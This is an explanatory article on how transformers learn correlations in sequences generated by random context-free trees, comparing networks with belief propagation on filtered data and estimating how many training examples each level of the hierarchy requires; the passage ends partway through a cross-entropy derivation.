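# How transformers learn longer-range correlations in sequence, and how attention layers rebuild hierarchical structure

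## Sequences generated by a tree, and how to predict a hidden symbol exactly

A transformer trained on sequences generated by a tree of hidden symbols learns correlations between neighbouring tokens first and those between distant tokens later. After training, its early layers tend to combine small blocks of tokens and its later layers larger ones, roughly following the tree from the bottom up.

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words in a language model, arbitrary symbols in most of the experiments below) and pass it through a stack of layers, in which every position can draw information from the others. It is hard to judge how well a transformer has learned the structure of English text, partly because nobody knows the true probability of a missing word. Linguists have long described sentences with context-free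 grammars, which are sets of rules that expand one abstract symbol into several others until only words remain. These expansions form a tree. A researcher who invents such a grammar and generates text from it knows every hidden symbol and can compute the right answer to any prediction problem given to the network.

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues at Bocconi University in Milan reported both halves of the finding in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), Cagnetta and Acevedo cite two later studies, from 2025 and 2026, in which networks also resolve the hidden symbols of a hierarchy one after another, over training and over depth.

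### Distance in the sequence, height in the tree

Two tokens are correlated when knowing one changes the odds of the other. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, measure this, for positions i and j and symbols μ and ν, with the quantity

C_ij(μ, ν) = P(X_i = μ and X_j = ν) − P(X_i = μ) × P(X_j = ν).

If the two tokens are independent, C_ij is zero for every choice of symbols. Its root mean square over all choices gives one number for the strength of the correlation between the two positions.

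The leaves of a tree don't influence each other directly. They are correlated only through the hidden symbols above them both. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute the joint probability of two leaves by tracing the path that connects them to the root, multiplying one transition probability for each rule on the path, and summing over the hidden symbols along the way. Each step is a random draw that weakens the correlation a little, so leaves joined by a longer path are less correlated. The path is longer when their nearest common ancestor is higher in the tree.

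A binary tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves. Leaf 16 shares a parent with leaf 15, a grandparent with leaves 13 and 14, a great-grandparent with leaves 9 to 12, and only the root with leaves 1 to 8. In general, the nearest common ancestor of the last leaf and the leaf t places before it is h generations up when t is from 2^(h−1) to 2^h − 1, so doubling the distance adds one generation.

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, showed how the dependence between tokens in a tree-generated sequence generally decays with distance. If each symbol has b children, two tokens τ places apart typically have their closest common ancestor about log_b τ generations up, so the path between them has about 2 log_b τ steps. If the dependence shrinks by a constant factor per step, it falls off as a power of τ. In a Markov chain, where each token depends directly only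 on the one before, it falls off exponentially. Lin and Tegmark found roughly power-law decay in English and French text, in Bach and in the human genome.

The distance between two leaves determines the height of their lowest common ancestor only when one of the leaves is at an end of the sequence. Leaves 8 and 9 are neighbours, yet their only common ancestor is the root, while leaves 1 and 8 are seven places apart and share an ancestor one generation below the root.

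### A tree model with adjustable range

Garnier-Brun and colleagues use the same vocabulary of q symbols at every level of the tree. They draw the root from a distribution p_0. A q × q × q transition tensor M gives the rules, where M_abc is the probability that a parent a produces the pair (b, c), left child first. Each child then produces its own pair according to the same M, independently of its sibling. After ℓ generations the bottom row contains 2^ℓ tokens.

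Each pair has at most one possible parent, so if M_abc is above zero, the pair (b, c) has probability zero under every parent other than a. Anyone who knows M can therefore work back from a complete sequence to the root with certainty, by repeatedly replacing each pair with its parent.

To fill in M, the researchers split the q² possible pairs evenly among the q parents. They draw a Gaussian random number ξ for each pair and give the pair a log-normal weight e^(σξ), then rescale the weights so that each parent's probabilities add up to one. The parameter σ, which they set to 1, controls how unequal the probabilities are. Their main experiments use q = 4 and ℓ = 4, so each symbol has 4 of the 16 pairs and each sequence has 16 tokens. Because every pair has a parent, all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible sequences can occur. The grammar affects only their frequencies, making some sequences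 far more common than others.

Grammars of real languages are more complicated in at least two ways. They have separate vocabularies for words and parts of speech, and their trees vary in shape from sentence to sentence. Fixing the tree's shape is a large simplification, and it makes the next method possible.

That device is filtering. Number the levels from the root, level 0, down to the leaves, level ℓ. To filter at level k, Garnier-Brun and colleagues skip the ordinary branching above level k and draw each of the 2^k symbols at that level separately, given only the root. They want each of these symbols to keep the odds it had in the full tree. So they sum one child out of M, which leaves two ordinary tables,

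M^L_ab = Σ_c M_abc for the left child, and M^R_ac = Σ_b M_abc for the right child,

and multiply the tables in the order of the left and right turns that lead from the root to the symbol in question. Below level k the branching proceeds as before.

With ℓ = 4 and k = 2, for instance, the 16 tokens fall into four blocks of four. Within each block of 2^(ℓ−k) tokens, filtering keeps the probability of any combination of tokens the same as in the full model. Different blocks are linked only through the root, so they remain weakly dependent but lose the finer coordination that came from the symbols between the root and level k. Filtering also means that the leaves no longer determine the root with certainty.

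At k = 0, the full hierarchy is intact. At k = ℓ, the leaves are drawn independently given the root, as in naive Bayes. The case k = 1 differs from k = 0 only in that the root's two children are no longer coordinated; everything beneath them is unchanged.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

Much of the theory concerns a close relative of this tree. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, or RHM, as a classification problem. The root is a class label, such as the kind of object in a picture, and the leaves are the low-level features that the network receives as input. Each hidden symbol expands into s symbols of the next level (s = 2 gives a binary tree). Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols, and every symbol has m equally likely expansions, which can be thought of as synonyms. The rules are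 unambiguous, as in the Bocconi model, and are otherwise drawn uniformly at random.

There are v^s possible strings of s symbols, and v parents with m expansions each, so m can be at most v^(s−1). If m reaches that limit, all sequences are possible and equally likely, and the correlations vanish. If m is smaller, some strings never occur, and the hierarchy can be detected in the data from their absence. Cagnetta and Acevedo train on sequences from a binary tree of depth 5 with v = 32 and m = 8. Only a quarter of all pairs are legal in this case, but a single root can still generate 8^31 different sequences, about 10^28.

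The Bocconi model differs from the RHM in that its rule probabilities are unequal and log-normal, and it uses one set of rules for the whole tree, where the RHM has a fresh set at each level. The RHM's equal probabilities and independent random rules let Cagnetta and Wyart calculate the average strength of the correlations exactly in the limit of large v and m. They found that the correlation falls in a staircase, staying flat over all distances that share the same ancestor height and then dropping. Garnier-Brun and colleagues see no such staircase in their data, and they leave to future work a formula for how much data their model requires. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies an intermediate case in which the rule probabilities can vary, and setting each of them to 1/m recovers the RHM.

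### Two training tasks and one attention layer

Garnier-Brun and colleagues train transformers on two problems. In one, root classification, the network receives all the leaves and must predict the root. Perfect accuracy is possible on unfiltered data because the leaves determine the root.

The other problem is masked language modelling, in which the network predicts a hidden token from the visible ones on both sides. *BERT* (2018) introduced this kind of training for text and predicted 15% of the tokens in each batch. The Bocconi group hides a single token at a random position, which is 6.25% of the input when the sequence has 16 tokens. No model can score perfectly on this task, because the tree makes random choices when generating a sequence and the visible tokens usually leave several candidates open. Studies of the RHM often use a simpler variant in which the hidden token is always the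 last.

Both tasks train the network with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct symbol. The training signal doesn't include the true probabilities, so if the network's outputs come to match them, it must have learned them from many examples.

The network in these experiments is a plain encoder, a transformer in which each position can look both left and right. It first turns each token into a vector x_i of d = 128 numbers that combines the identity of the symbol with its position. An attention layer then multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value:

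query_i = W_Q x_i, key_i = W_K x_i, value_i = W_V x_i.

The dot product of query_i with key_j scores how relevant position j is to position i. The layer divides the scores by √d and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, so that the weights in each row are positive and add up to one:

A_ij = exp(query_i · key_j / √d) / Σ_n exp(query_i · key_n / √d).

The output at position i is the weighted average Σ_j A_ij value_j. The weights A form the attention map, which is a 16 by 16 grid for these sequences. Position i takes a plain average of all 16 values if every cell in row i is 1/16, and approximately copies a single value if one cell holds nearly all the weight.

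The network adds this output to the original vector and normalises the result. It then passes the vector at each position separately through a two-layer network with 2,048 hidden units, and adds and normalises again. Information moves between positions only in the attention step. Garnier-Brun and colleagues give each layer a single attention map and use one layer per level of the tree, so four layers for the 16-token sequences.

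### Belief propagation

Someone who knows M could find the probability of a masked leaf by brute force, adding up the probabilities of every possible assignment of the hidden symbols. With q = 4 and ℓ = 4 there are 15 hidden symbols and about a billion assignments. Belief propagation, which Judea Pearl devised in 1982 as an exact method for trees, gets the same answer at a cost proportional to the size of the tree. (It is a special case of the inside-outside algorithm, which also handles grammars whose trees vary in shape.)

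The algorithm passes messages along the edges of the tree, each message being a list of q numbers, one per symbol. It starts at the bottom. The message from a visible leaf has all its weight on the observed symbol, while the message from a masked leaf has equal weight on every symbol. At a parent node, the messages up_left and up_right from the two children combine into

up(a) ∝ Σ_bc M_abc × up_left(b) × up_right(c),

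where ∝ means "rescale so that the numbers add up to one". Before rescaling, up(a) measures how likely the visible leaves under this node would be if its symbol were a. The computation repeats level by level until it reaches the root.

Then the messages travel back down. At the root, the downward message is p_0. From any node with downward message down(a), the left child receives

down_left(b) ∝ Σ_ac M_abc × down(a) × up_right(c),

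and the right child receives the mirror image. This message collects the evidence from everywhere outside the child's own part of the tree, including from its sibling. The product of the upward and downward messages at a node, rescaled, is the exact probability of each symbol there. For a masked leaf the upward message is flat, so the downward message is already the answer. Root classification needs only the upward pass.

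On a filtered tree, the procedure changes only near the top. Each of the 2^k symbols at level k sends its message directly to the root, using the table P(x_j = b | x_0 = a) obtained from the products of M^L and M^R. The root multiplies these messages and sends back to each symbol the product of p_0 and the messages from all the other symbols. The calculation takes 2(ℓ − k + 1) steps.

This version, called BP_k, gives exact predictions for data filtered at level k. On unfiltered data, it takes full account of the structure inside blocks of 2^(ℓ−k) tokens but treats the blocks as independent once the root is fixed. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, describe it as an observer that resolves exactly ℓ − k levels of the hierarchy. We can therefore compare a partly trained network's predictions with those of BP_ℓ through BP_0 to see how much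 of the tree the network is using.

### One masked leaf, three answers

A tree with two symbols and two levels is small enough to work out by hand. Let the root be 1 or 2 with equal probability. Symbol 1 produces the pair (1, 1) with probability 0.8 and (2, 2) with probability 0.2. Symbol 2 produces (1, 2) with probability 0.6 and (2, 1) with probability 0.4. All four possible pairs are in use, so the visible leaves help in guessing a masked one only because each symbol's two pairs have unequal probabilities.

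If the first of the four leaves is masked and the other three are 1, how likely is the masked leaf to be 1 too?

**BP_2** treats the leaves as independent given the root. It needs the probability that each leaf is 1 for either root. From the rules, a parent 1 has a left child 1 with probability 0.8, and so does its right child; a parent 2 has a left child 1 with probability 0.6 and a right child 1 with probability 0.4. Two steps down from root 1, the first leaf is therefore 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76. The same sum for the other leaves gives:

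| Probability that the leaf is 1 | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the root is 1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| If the root is 2 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The three visible leaves have probability 0.72 × 0.76 × 0.72 = 0.394 under root 1 and 0.64 × 0.68 × 0.56 = 0.244 under root 2. Given these leaves, root 1 has probability 0.394 / (0.394 + 0.244) = 0.618. The prediction for the masked leaf is 0.618 × 0.76 + 0.382 × 0.72 = 0.745. With no visible leaves it would have been 0.740, so the three leaves barely change BP_2's prediction.

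**BP_1** uses the fact that leaves come in pairs. Only symbol 1 can produce (1, 1), so the parent of leaves 3 and 4 must be 1. A root of 1 has a right child of 1 with probability 0.8, and a root of 2 does with probability 0.4, so the root is 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. The left parent is drawn independently of the right one given the root, so it is 1 with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.733.

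The second leaf is visible and equals 1. If the left parent is 1, it must have produced the pair (1, 1), which it does with probability 0.8, and the masked leaf is 1. If the left parent is 2, it must have produced the pair (2, 1), which it does with probability 0.4, and the masked leaf is 2. Multiplying by the probability of each left parent gives weights of 0.733 × 0.8 = 0.587 and 0.267 × 0.4 = 0.107, so the masked leaf is 1 with probability 0.587 / 0.693 = 0.846.

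**BP_0** also uses the rule at the top of the tree. The right parent is 1, as before. Root 1 can only have produced it in the pair (1, 1), and root 2 only in the pair (2, 1), so the left parent has the same symbol as the root and is 1 with probability 2/3. BP_1 gave 0.733 because it also allowed root 2 to produce the pair (1, 1), which the grammar forbids. With 2/3, the weights become 0.667 × 0.8 = 0.533 and 0.333 × 0.4 = 0.133, and the masked leaf is 1 with probability 0.533 / 0.667 = 0.800.

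So the estimate rises and then falls partway back as the calculation includes more of the tree. The last correction depends on a weak correlation. In this grammar, the probability that leaves 1 and 2 are both 1 exceeds the product of their separate probabilities by 0.057. For leaves 1 and 3, which meet only at the root, the difference is −0.0008.

To say how far apart two such predictions are, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a reference distribution u and an approximation v it is

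D(u ‖ v) = Σ_a u(a) × log(u(a) / v(a)),

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the sequence above, the divergence of BP_2 from the exact answer is 0.0085 nats and that of BP_1 is 0.0076, hardly a difference. A single sequence can mislead in this way, and experimenters average over many. Over all eight settings of the three visible leaves, each weighted by how often the full tree generates it, the averages are 0.039 nats for BP_2 and 0.013 for BP_1. BP_2 does so much worse because its answer can never leave the range from 0.72 to 0.76, whatever the visible leaves are, while the true probability runs from 0.50 to 0.86.

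## Why weaker long-range correlations take more data to learn

In the two-symbol grammar above, the correlation was 0.057 between leaves 1 and 2 and −0.0008 between leaves 1 and 3. An estimate of either correlation from P training sequences is typically off by about 0.2/√P. This error drops below 0.057 with fewer than 20 sequences, but it takes about 60,000 sequences to drop below the second correlation, which is 0.0008 in magnitude.

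In Cagnetta and Wyart's theory of learning, a network can use a correlation only if it stands out from sampling noise, the accidental correlations that every finite training set contains. Correlations between tokens weaken as their common ancestor gets higher in the tree, so each further level takes more examples to learn. Cagnetta and Wyart calculated how many more are needed in the Random Hierarchy Model.

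### How fast the correlations shrink

Take a binary tree, and measure the strength of a correlation by S, the sum of C_ij(μ, ν)² over all v² pairs of symbols.

For two siblings, S follows from counting. If all symbols are equally common and the siblings are independent, each of the v² pairs has probability 1/v². In the RHM only vm pairs are legal. Each of these has probability 1/(vm), and the others never occur. Adding up the squared differences gives

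S = 1/(vm) − 1/v² = (1 − m/v) / (vm).

With v = 32 and m = 8, 256 of the 1,024 pairs are legal and S is about 2.9 × 10⁻³.

Now replace one of the siblings by its own left child. A parent a has left child b with a probability equal to the share of a's m rules that put b on the left. Over random draws of the rules, this probability averages 1/v, with a variance of about 1/(vm). The average is the same for every parent, so it carries no information about which parent it was. Only the random variation around it passes the correlation on, and the effect is to divide S by m. The same happens for each further generation, on either side. For two symbols that lie h and h′ levels below their common ancestor,

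S ≈ (1 − m/v) / (v × m^(h+h′−1)).

The exponent is the number of rules on the path between them, counting the rule at their common ancestor once. The formula is an average over randomly drawn grammars, so a single grammar can deviate from it.

For two tokens, h = h′, and raising their common ancestor by one level adds a rule on each side. This reduces S by a factor of m², which is 64 here.

| Height of common ancestor | Distance from the last token | S for two tokens | Sequences needed | S for the last token and a hidden symbol just below the ancestor |
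|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 340 | (the symbol is itself a token) |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 22,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 4 to 7 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 million | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 8 to 15 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 89 million | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

The fourth column comes from the size of the noise. A pair of symbols with probability p turns up in a sample of P sequences with a frequency that is off by about √(p/P). Here p is close to 1/v², so the squared error is about 1/(v²P) for each pair of symbols and 1/P for all v² of them together. The correlation emerges from the noise when S exceeds 1/P, which for a common ancestor at height ℓ means more than

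P_ℓ = v × m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v)

sequences. Cagnetta and Wyart read the main factor as the number of choices that fix the two tokens: v for the common ancestor, m for its rule, and m² for each generation below that. With 100,000 sequences, the correlations are measurable up to a distance of three tokens and no further. A limited training set acts like a short context window, even if the network has access to the whole sequence.

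### From correlations to hidden symbols

Predicting the last token well takes more than measuring how strongly each distant token correlates with it. Counting how often each full context occurs quickly becomes impractical as contexts grow, because a subtree with 8 leaves can produce 32 × 8⁷ strings, about 67 million, and one with 16 leaves about 10¹⁵. Someone who knew the hidden symbols would need far less data, because in a tree with 16 leaves, the last token depends on the other 15 only through its sibling, its parent's sibling, its grandparent's sibling, its great-grandparent's sibling and the root.

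A learner can use correlations to find these symbols. Consider leaves 13 and 14, whose parent is the sibling of the last token's parent. This pair is correlated with the last token only through the pair's parent, so the m pairs that this parent could have produced, its synonyms, all have the same correlation with the last token. A learner can therefore group pairs with equal correlations, and each group stands for one hidden symbol. A particular pair is rarer than a single token, so its correlation is smaller, but the noise shrinks by the same factor of √m. The number of sequences needed is still P_2, about 22,000 in the example.

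Once the learner has the hidden symbols, it can use stronger correlations. The lowest common ancestor of the last token and any of tokens 9 to 12 is at height 3, and the correlation between the two tokens has S = 7.2 × 10⁻⁷. Replacing the earlier token with its parent removes one rule from the path and raises S eightfold. Replacing it with its grandparent, which lies just below the common ancestor, raises S to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. If the learner always uses the highest available hidden symbol in place of the earlier token, the path lengthens only on the last token's side, and S falls by a factor of 8 per level instead of 64. The last column of the table shows this case.

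So each level that a network has worked out makes the next one easier to detect. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026), a theoretical study of how much data different training objectives need, describes the reconstructed symbols as coarse context variables for the levels above. According to the paper, the saving is limited because the total data requirement depends on the longest path over which the network has to relate a group of symbols to its target. For example, a network must find the parents of tokens 9 to 12 before it can use their grandparent. If it has to find those parents from the tokens' own correlations with the last token, it still faces the full 64-fold drop.

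### The expected plateaus in the loss

If levels become learnable one at a time, the loss should fall in steps. The number of values the last token could still take determines the height of each step.

All sequences an RHM grammar can produce are about equally likely. The best prediction from a given context therefore spreads its probability evenly over the N symbols the grammar allows, and its loss is the average of log N. With no context, all 32 symbols are possible and the loss is log 32 = 3.47 nats.

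Suppose the network uses only the last token's sibling. The true value is always possible. Each of the other 31 is possible if it forms a legal pair with the sibling, and of the 1,023 other pairs, 255 are legal. On average,

N = 1 + 31 × 255/1,023 ≈ 8.7.

With the nearest three tokens, the same reasoning applied one level up leaves about 8.7 candidates for the last token's parent. Together these have about 70 legal pairs, compared with 256 for all 32 symbols, so N falls to 1 + 31 × 69/1,023 ≈ 3.1. The next two levels reduce it to 1.7 and 1.4, and no amount of context would bring the average below 1.28.

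Taking logarithms gives plateaus at about 2.17, 1.13, 0.54 and 0.33 nats. These are upper bounds, since the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Cagnetta and colleagues (2025) avoided the approximation by running belief propagation on 64 random grammars and averaging the exact losses.

Cagnetta and Wyart tested the prediction on three-layer, attention-only transformers with 16 attention maps per layer, using a tree of depth 3 with v = 32 and m = 8 or 11. As the training set grew, the test loss fell in steps whose heights and training set sizes agreed well qualitatively with the prediction. When they gave the network only the nearest 2^ℓ − 1 tokens, the loss followed the first ℓ steps and then stopped falling, so each step probably comes from using a longer stretch of context. They confirmed quantitatively how the data requirement scales with m only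 for the first two steps, and in convolutional networks rather than transformers.

A falling loss doesn't show that the network has reconstructed hidden symbols, so they also altered the input in two ways. They either swapped a hidden symbol for another and regenerated everything below it, or kept the symbol and redrew only the rule applied to it, which changes the tokens but not the symbol they stand for. In convolutional networks trained on enough data, the internal representation responded to the first change but hardly at all to the second. It became insensitive to the second change at about the same training set sizes as the steps in the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues saw the same pattern emerge in the last layer of a four-layer transformer, one level after another during training. Cagnetta and Acevedo have since measured the plateaus in a larger transformer trained on a tree of depth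 5.

### Why convolutional networks need less data

A convolutional network applies a small filter at regular intervals along the sequence, with the same weights everywhere. Cagnetta and colleagues matched such a network to the tree's structure. Each filter covers one pair of symbols, neighbouring filters don't overlap, and there is one layer per level.

The RHM uses the same rules at every position in a level. A network that has learned from leaves 13 and 14 which pairs are synonyms could therefore apply this knowledge to all the other pairs at once. It would then find the next level by correlating the last token with pairs of hidden symbols, never having to detect the faint correlations of distant tokens. To infer hidden symbols up to height ℓ, this strategy needs about

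v × m^(ℓ+2) / (1 − m/v) sequences, compared with v × m^(2ℓ+1) / (1 − m/v)

for a learner that has to work out each position separately. (The second formula is P_ℓ from above moved up by one level, because a hidden symbol at height ℓ meets the last token's branch at height ℓ + 1 or higher.) With v = 32 and m = 8, both come to about 22,000 for the first level of hidden symbols. For the third, the shared strategy needs 1.4 million sequences and the separate one 89 million.

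Measured losses fell at the faster rate for convolutional networks and at the slower rate for transformers. Learning each level of the tree multiplies the remaining excess loss by roughly m/v. In the example, the excess falls to about a quarter with every 64-fold increase in data for a transformer, or every 8-fold increase for a convolutional network. The training algorithm didn't explain the gap. A transformer trained with plain stochastic gradient descent lagged behind one trained with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter, but only by a constant factor.

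To find the cause, the researchers also trained locally connected networks, which have the same small windows as the convolutional ones but separate weights at every position. Their loss followed that of the convolutional networks for the first two steps. From the third step on, it fell later, and the curve was shaped like the transformer's. Sharing weights across positions therefore seems to account for most of the convolutional networks' advantage. It can't explain all of it, because a transformer also applies the same matrices at every position. The windows of a convolutional network built to match the tree also group the symbols that belong together, while a transformer has to learn these groupings from the data.

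### What has been proved

The argument so far shows when the data contain the information needed for each level, but not whether a network trained by gradient descent finds it. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that they have no proof that it does, and Cagnetta and colleagues explicitly assume that a learner discovers a level when the corresponding correlations become detectable.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) give a proof for a different case in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. Their network is convolutional, with one layer per level of the tree, and its windows match the tree because they assume the number of children per symbol is known. The network learns to predict the root from the leaves without receiving the hidden symbols.

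They train the layers one at a time, from the bottom up. Each layer applies a fixed random nonlinear function to its input and multiplies the result by a trainable matrix. Gradient descent fits this matrix to predict the root directly from the first block of symbols at that level, without using the layers above. Each stage is therefore a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, which has a single optimum that gradient descent reliably reaches.

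After training, the layer turns each block into an approximate probability distribution over roots. Synonymous blocks have the same distribution, so their outputs are close together, and the next layer can treat each cluster as one symbol. Most of the proof shows that the errors don't grow out of control as layers are added.

For a tree of depth L, the procedure needs about m^L examples, up to factors that grow more slowly. This matches an earlier estimate for deep networks by the researchers who introduced the RHM. They also conjectured that a shallow network needs about m^(2^L) examples on a binary tree. For m = 8 and L = 3, that is about 17 million examples, compared with 512 for a deep network. Ren and colleagues prove only the half of the conjecture about deep networks. Their theorem requires that no legal block is too rare and that blocks with different parents differ enough in what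 they imply about the root. They show that randomly drawn rules very probably satisfy both conditions in a certain range of sizes, provided the first symbol of each block is equally likely to take any value.

The proof makes it more plausible that gradient descent can build a hierarchy from weak correlations. It does not explain why a transformer would learn short-range correlations before long-range ones, because the network in the proof has no attention and its training schedule requires the lowest layer to be trained first. In root classification, the lowest level is also the hardest to learn, because its symbols are furthest from the root.

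### More examples or more training steps

The signal-to-noise argument supports the claim that a network learns more levels if it has more data, because a larger P reduces the noise and lets weaker correlations emerge. It does not support the separate claim that a network learns more levels if it trains for longer on the same data.

Cagnetta and Wyart tested that claim by training separate networks on datasets of different sizes. Research on diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, also supports it. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) extends Cagnetta and Wyart's result from predicting one token to generating whole sequences. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), the generated sequences begin to follow the grammar up to a given level when the amount of data matches the requirement calculated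 for that level.

In their 2025 experiments, Cagnetta and colleagues trained the network on 128 newly generated sequences at every step. The number of examples therefore grew in proportion to the number of steps, so the curves can't separate the effect of more examples from that of more steps.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained repeatedly on fixed sets of 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) sequences for root classification and 2¹⁸ for masked language modelling. Each step brings new examples only during the first pass. After that, the sampling noise stays the same, so any correlation that is detectable at the end of training was already detectable after the first pass. If the network goes on to learn new levels, something other than the amount of data must be responsible. A plausible explanation is that stronger correlations produce larger gradients, so the weights that use them grow sooner. The noise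 calculation does not cover these training dynamics.

The formula for S also doesn't apply to their log-normal grammar, where entering v = m = 4 gives S = 0, which would mean no correlations. The correlations in their data come from the unequal rule probabilities and lack the staircase decay that produces the sharp thresholds of the RHM. Longer paths through the tree still tend to weaken a correlation, so the order in which their transformers learned the levels is consistent with the theory, though not derived from it.

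## The order in which a transformer learned the levels of a tree

Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested their four-layer transformers repeatedly during training to see when each level of the tree began to affect the answers. They started from random weights and trained with Adam at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴, updating the weights after every 32 sequences. An epoch, or one pass through the training set, took 4,096 updates for root classification, which had 2¹⁷ sequences, and 8,192 for masked language modelling, which had 2¹⁸.

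In root classification, a final linear layer takes the vectors from all 16 positions (2,048 numbers) and turns them into one score for each of the four possible roots. In masked language modelling, the final layer receives only the 128 numbers at the masked position, so anything the network infers about the missing token from the other 15 must reach that position first.

### Accuracy on data with the upper levels removed

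The researchers trained a network only on data with the full hierarchy (k = 0). During training, they measured its accuracy on five test sets, from k = 0 to k = 4, where only the root links the tokens.

In root classification, accuracy rose on all five sets during the first epochs. It then fell on the most heavily filtered data but kept rising on the full data. By the end, the network's accuracy on every set matched that of BP_0, the version of belief propagation that assumes the full tree.

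Further training makes a network worse on data with less structure. The two-symbol grammar from the worked example above shows why this should happen. Its tree has two levels, so there are three versions of belief propagation and three degrees of filtering. The table gives the percentage of roots that each version identifies correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

| Algorithm | Full data (k = 0) | Filtered at k = 1 | Filtered at k = 2 |
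|---|---|---|---|
| BP_2 | 50 | 60 | 59 |
| BP_1 | 80 | 70 | 54 |
| BP_0 | 100 | 60 | 51 |

Each algorithm is the best one for the data it assumes. Suppose a network starts by guessing and then behaves like BP_2, BP_1 and BP_0 in turn. On the data filtered at k = 2, its accuracy rises from 50% to 59% and then falls to 54% and 51%. On the data filtered at k = 1, the peak comes one stage later, at 70%, and on the full data accuracy never falls.

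The drop from 70% to 60% comes entirely from sequences in which both of the root's children are 2. In the full grammar only root 1 can produce that pair, so BP_0 predicts root 1 with certainty. Filtering at k = 1 draws the two children independently, so root 2 produces two 2s with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, compared with 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for root 1. BP_0 is therefore wrong about these sequences six times out of seven, while BP_1 is right six times out of seven because it treats the children as independent.

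A network that relies on the coordination between distant blocks will make errors where filtering has removed it, so a fall in accuracy on filtered data is a sign that the network has begun to use longer-range structure. The fall alone would be weak evidence, since a network that was memorising its training sequences might also get worse on unfamiliar data. But memorisation would not explain why accuracy on new sequences from the full grammar was rising at the same time, or why accuracy on each filtered set settled at the value computed for BP_0.

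The researchers also did the reverse, training networks on filtered data and testing them on full data. Each network reached the accuracy of the version of belief propagation that matched its training data, so the networks used only the structure present in that data. In the two-symbol grammar, a network trained on data filtered at k = 1 would score 80% on the full data, although 100% is possible.

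Networks trained on data with intermediate filtering needed notably more examples to reach their best accuracy than those trained on the full hierarchy. Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute this to weaker correlations between distant tokens in the filtered data. For one comparison of trained classifiers, they used 2²⁰ (about a million) filtered sequences and 2¹⁷ unfiltered ones.

### Distance from five algorithms

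We can't tell what a network has learned from its accuracy on a single test set. In the table, BP_2 and BP_0 both score 60% on the data filtered at k = 1, although they use very different parts of the tree. Accuracy also depends only on which symbol gets the highest probability, so it doesn't measure how confident the network is.

The other measurement avoids both problems. At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the network and all five algorithms, BP_4 to BP_0, the same unfiltered sequences. They calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities and those of each algorithm, averaged over the sequences. The algorithms use the true rule probabilities and don't change during training, so they serve as fixed reference points. If the network's predictions come close to BP_2's before approaching BP_0's, their divergence from BP_2's falls and then rises. The minimum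 shows when the network uses blocks of four tokens but little beyond them.

In both tasks, the network's predictions approached those of the algorithms one after another, starting with the ones that assume the least structure and ending with BP_0. In masked language modelling, a network that follows this order first learns to use the masked token's sibling, then the neighbouring pair, and then the other four tokens in its half of the sequence. This order only loosely matches distance in the sequence. When leaf 8 is masked, the network should learn to use leaf 1's place in the hierarchy before leaf 9's, even though leaf 9 is next to leaf 8.

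### Ten epochs or a thousand

Root classification took about 10 epochs (roughly 40,000 updates), while masked language modelling took about 1,000 epochs (roughly 8 million updates). Masked language modelling also needed more training sequences to reach the best possible accuracy.

The difference comes from the training labels. In root classification, the label is the symbol at the top of the tree, and every leaf is directly correlated with it. In the two-symbol grammar, the probability that the root and a given leaf are both 1 exceeds the product of their separate probabilities by 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the leaf. For leaves 1 and 3, which are related only through the root, the corresponding difference has a magnitude of only 0.0008. A network trained on root labels can therefore use the larger correlations from the start, while one trained to predict a masked leaf is not given the root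 and must learn the top of the tree from the small correlations between leaves like these.

A classifier can therefore learn something about both the top of the tree and neighbouring tokens at the same time. Garnier-Brun and colleagues report that in the first epochs, their network learned both the correlations between leaves and root and the short-range correlations among the leaves. The stages are visible in its accuracy curves, but they overlap.

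In masked language modelling, the accuracies on the five test sets formed what the researchers call a clean "staircase", as the network learned the levels of the tree one at a time from the bottom up. They note that this order agrees with Cagnetta and Wyart's argument that stronger correlations emerge from the sampling noise first. Masked language modelling is the better test of the claim that short-range structure is learned first, because its labels don't include the hidden symbols.

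### Exact probabilities from hard labels

After training, the networks gave the right symbol the highest probability, and their outputs were close to the exact probabilities. The networks acquired this closeness, called calibration, even though each training label contains only one symbol.

The cross-entropy loss explains how a network can learn probabilities from such labels. In the worked example with three visible 1s, the masked leaf is 1 with probability 0.8. If a network meets this context many times, the label is 1 in four cases out of five and 2 in the fifth. If the network gives symbol 1 the probability v, its average loss is

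−0.8 × log v − 0.2 × log(1 − v).

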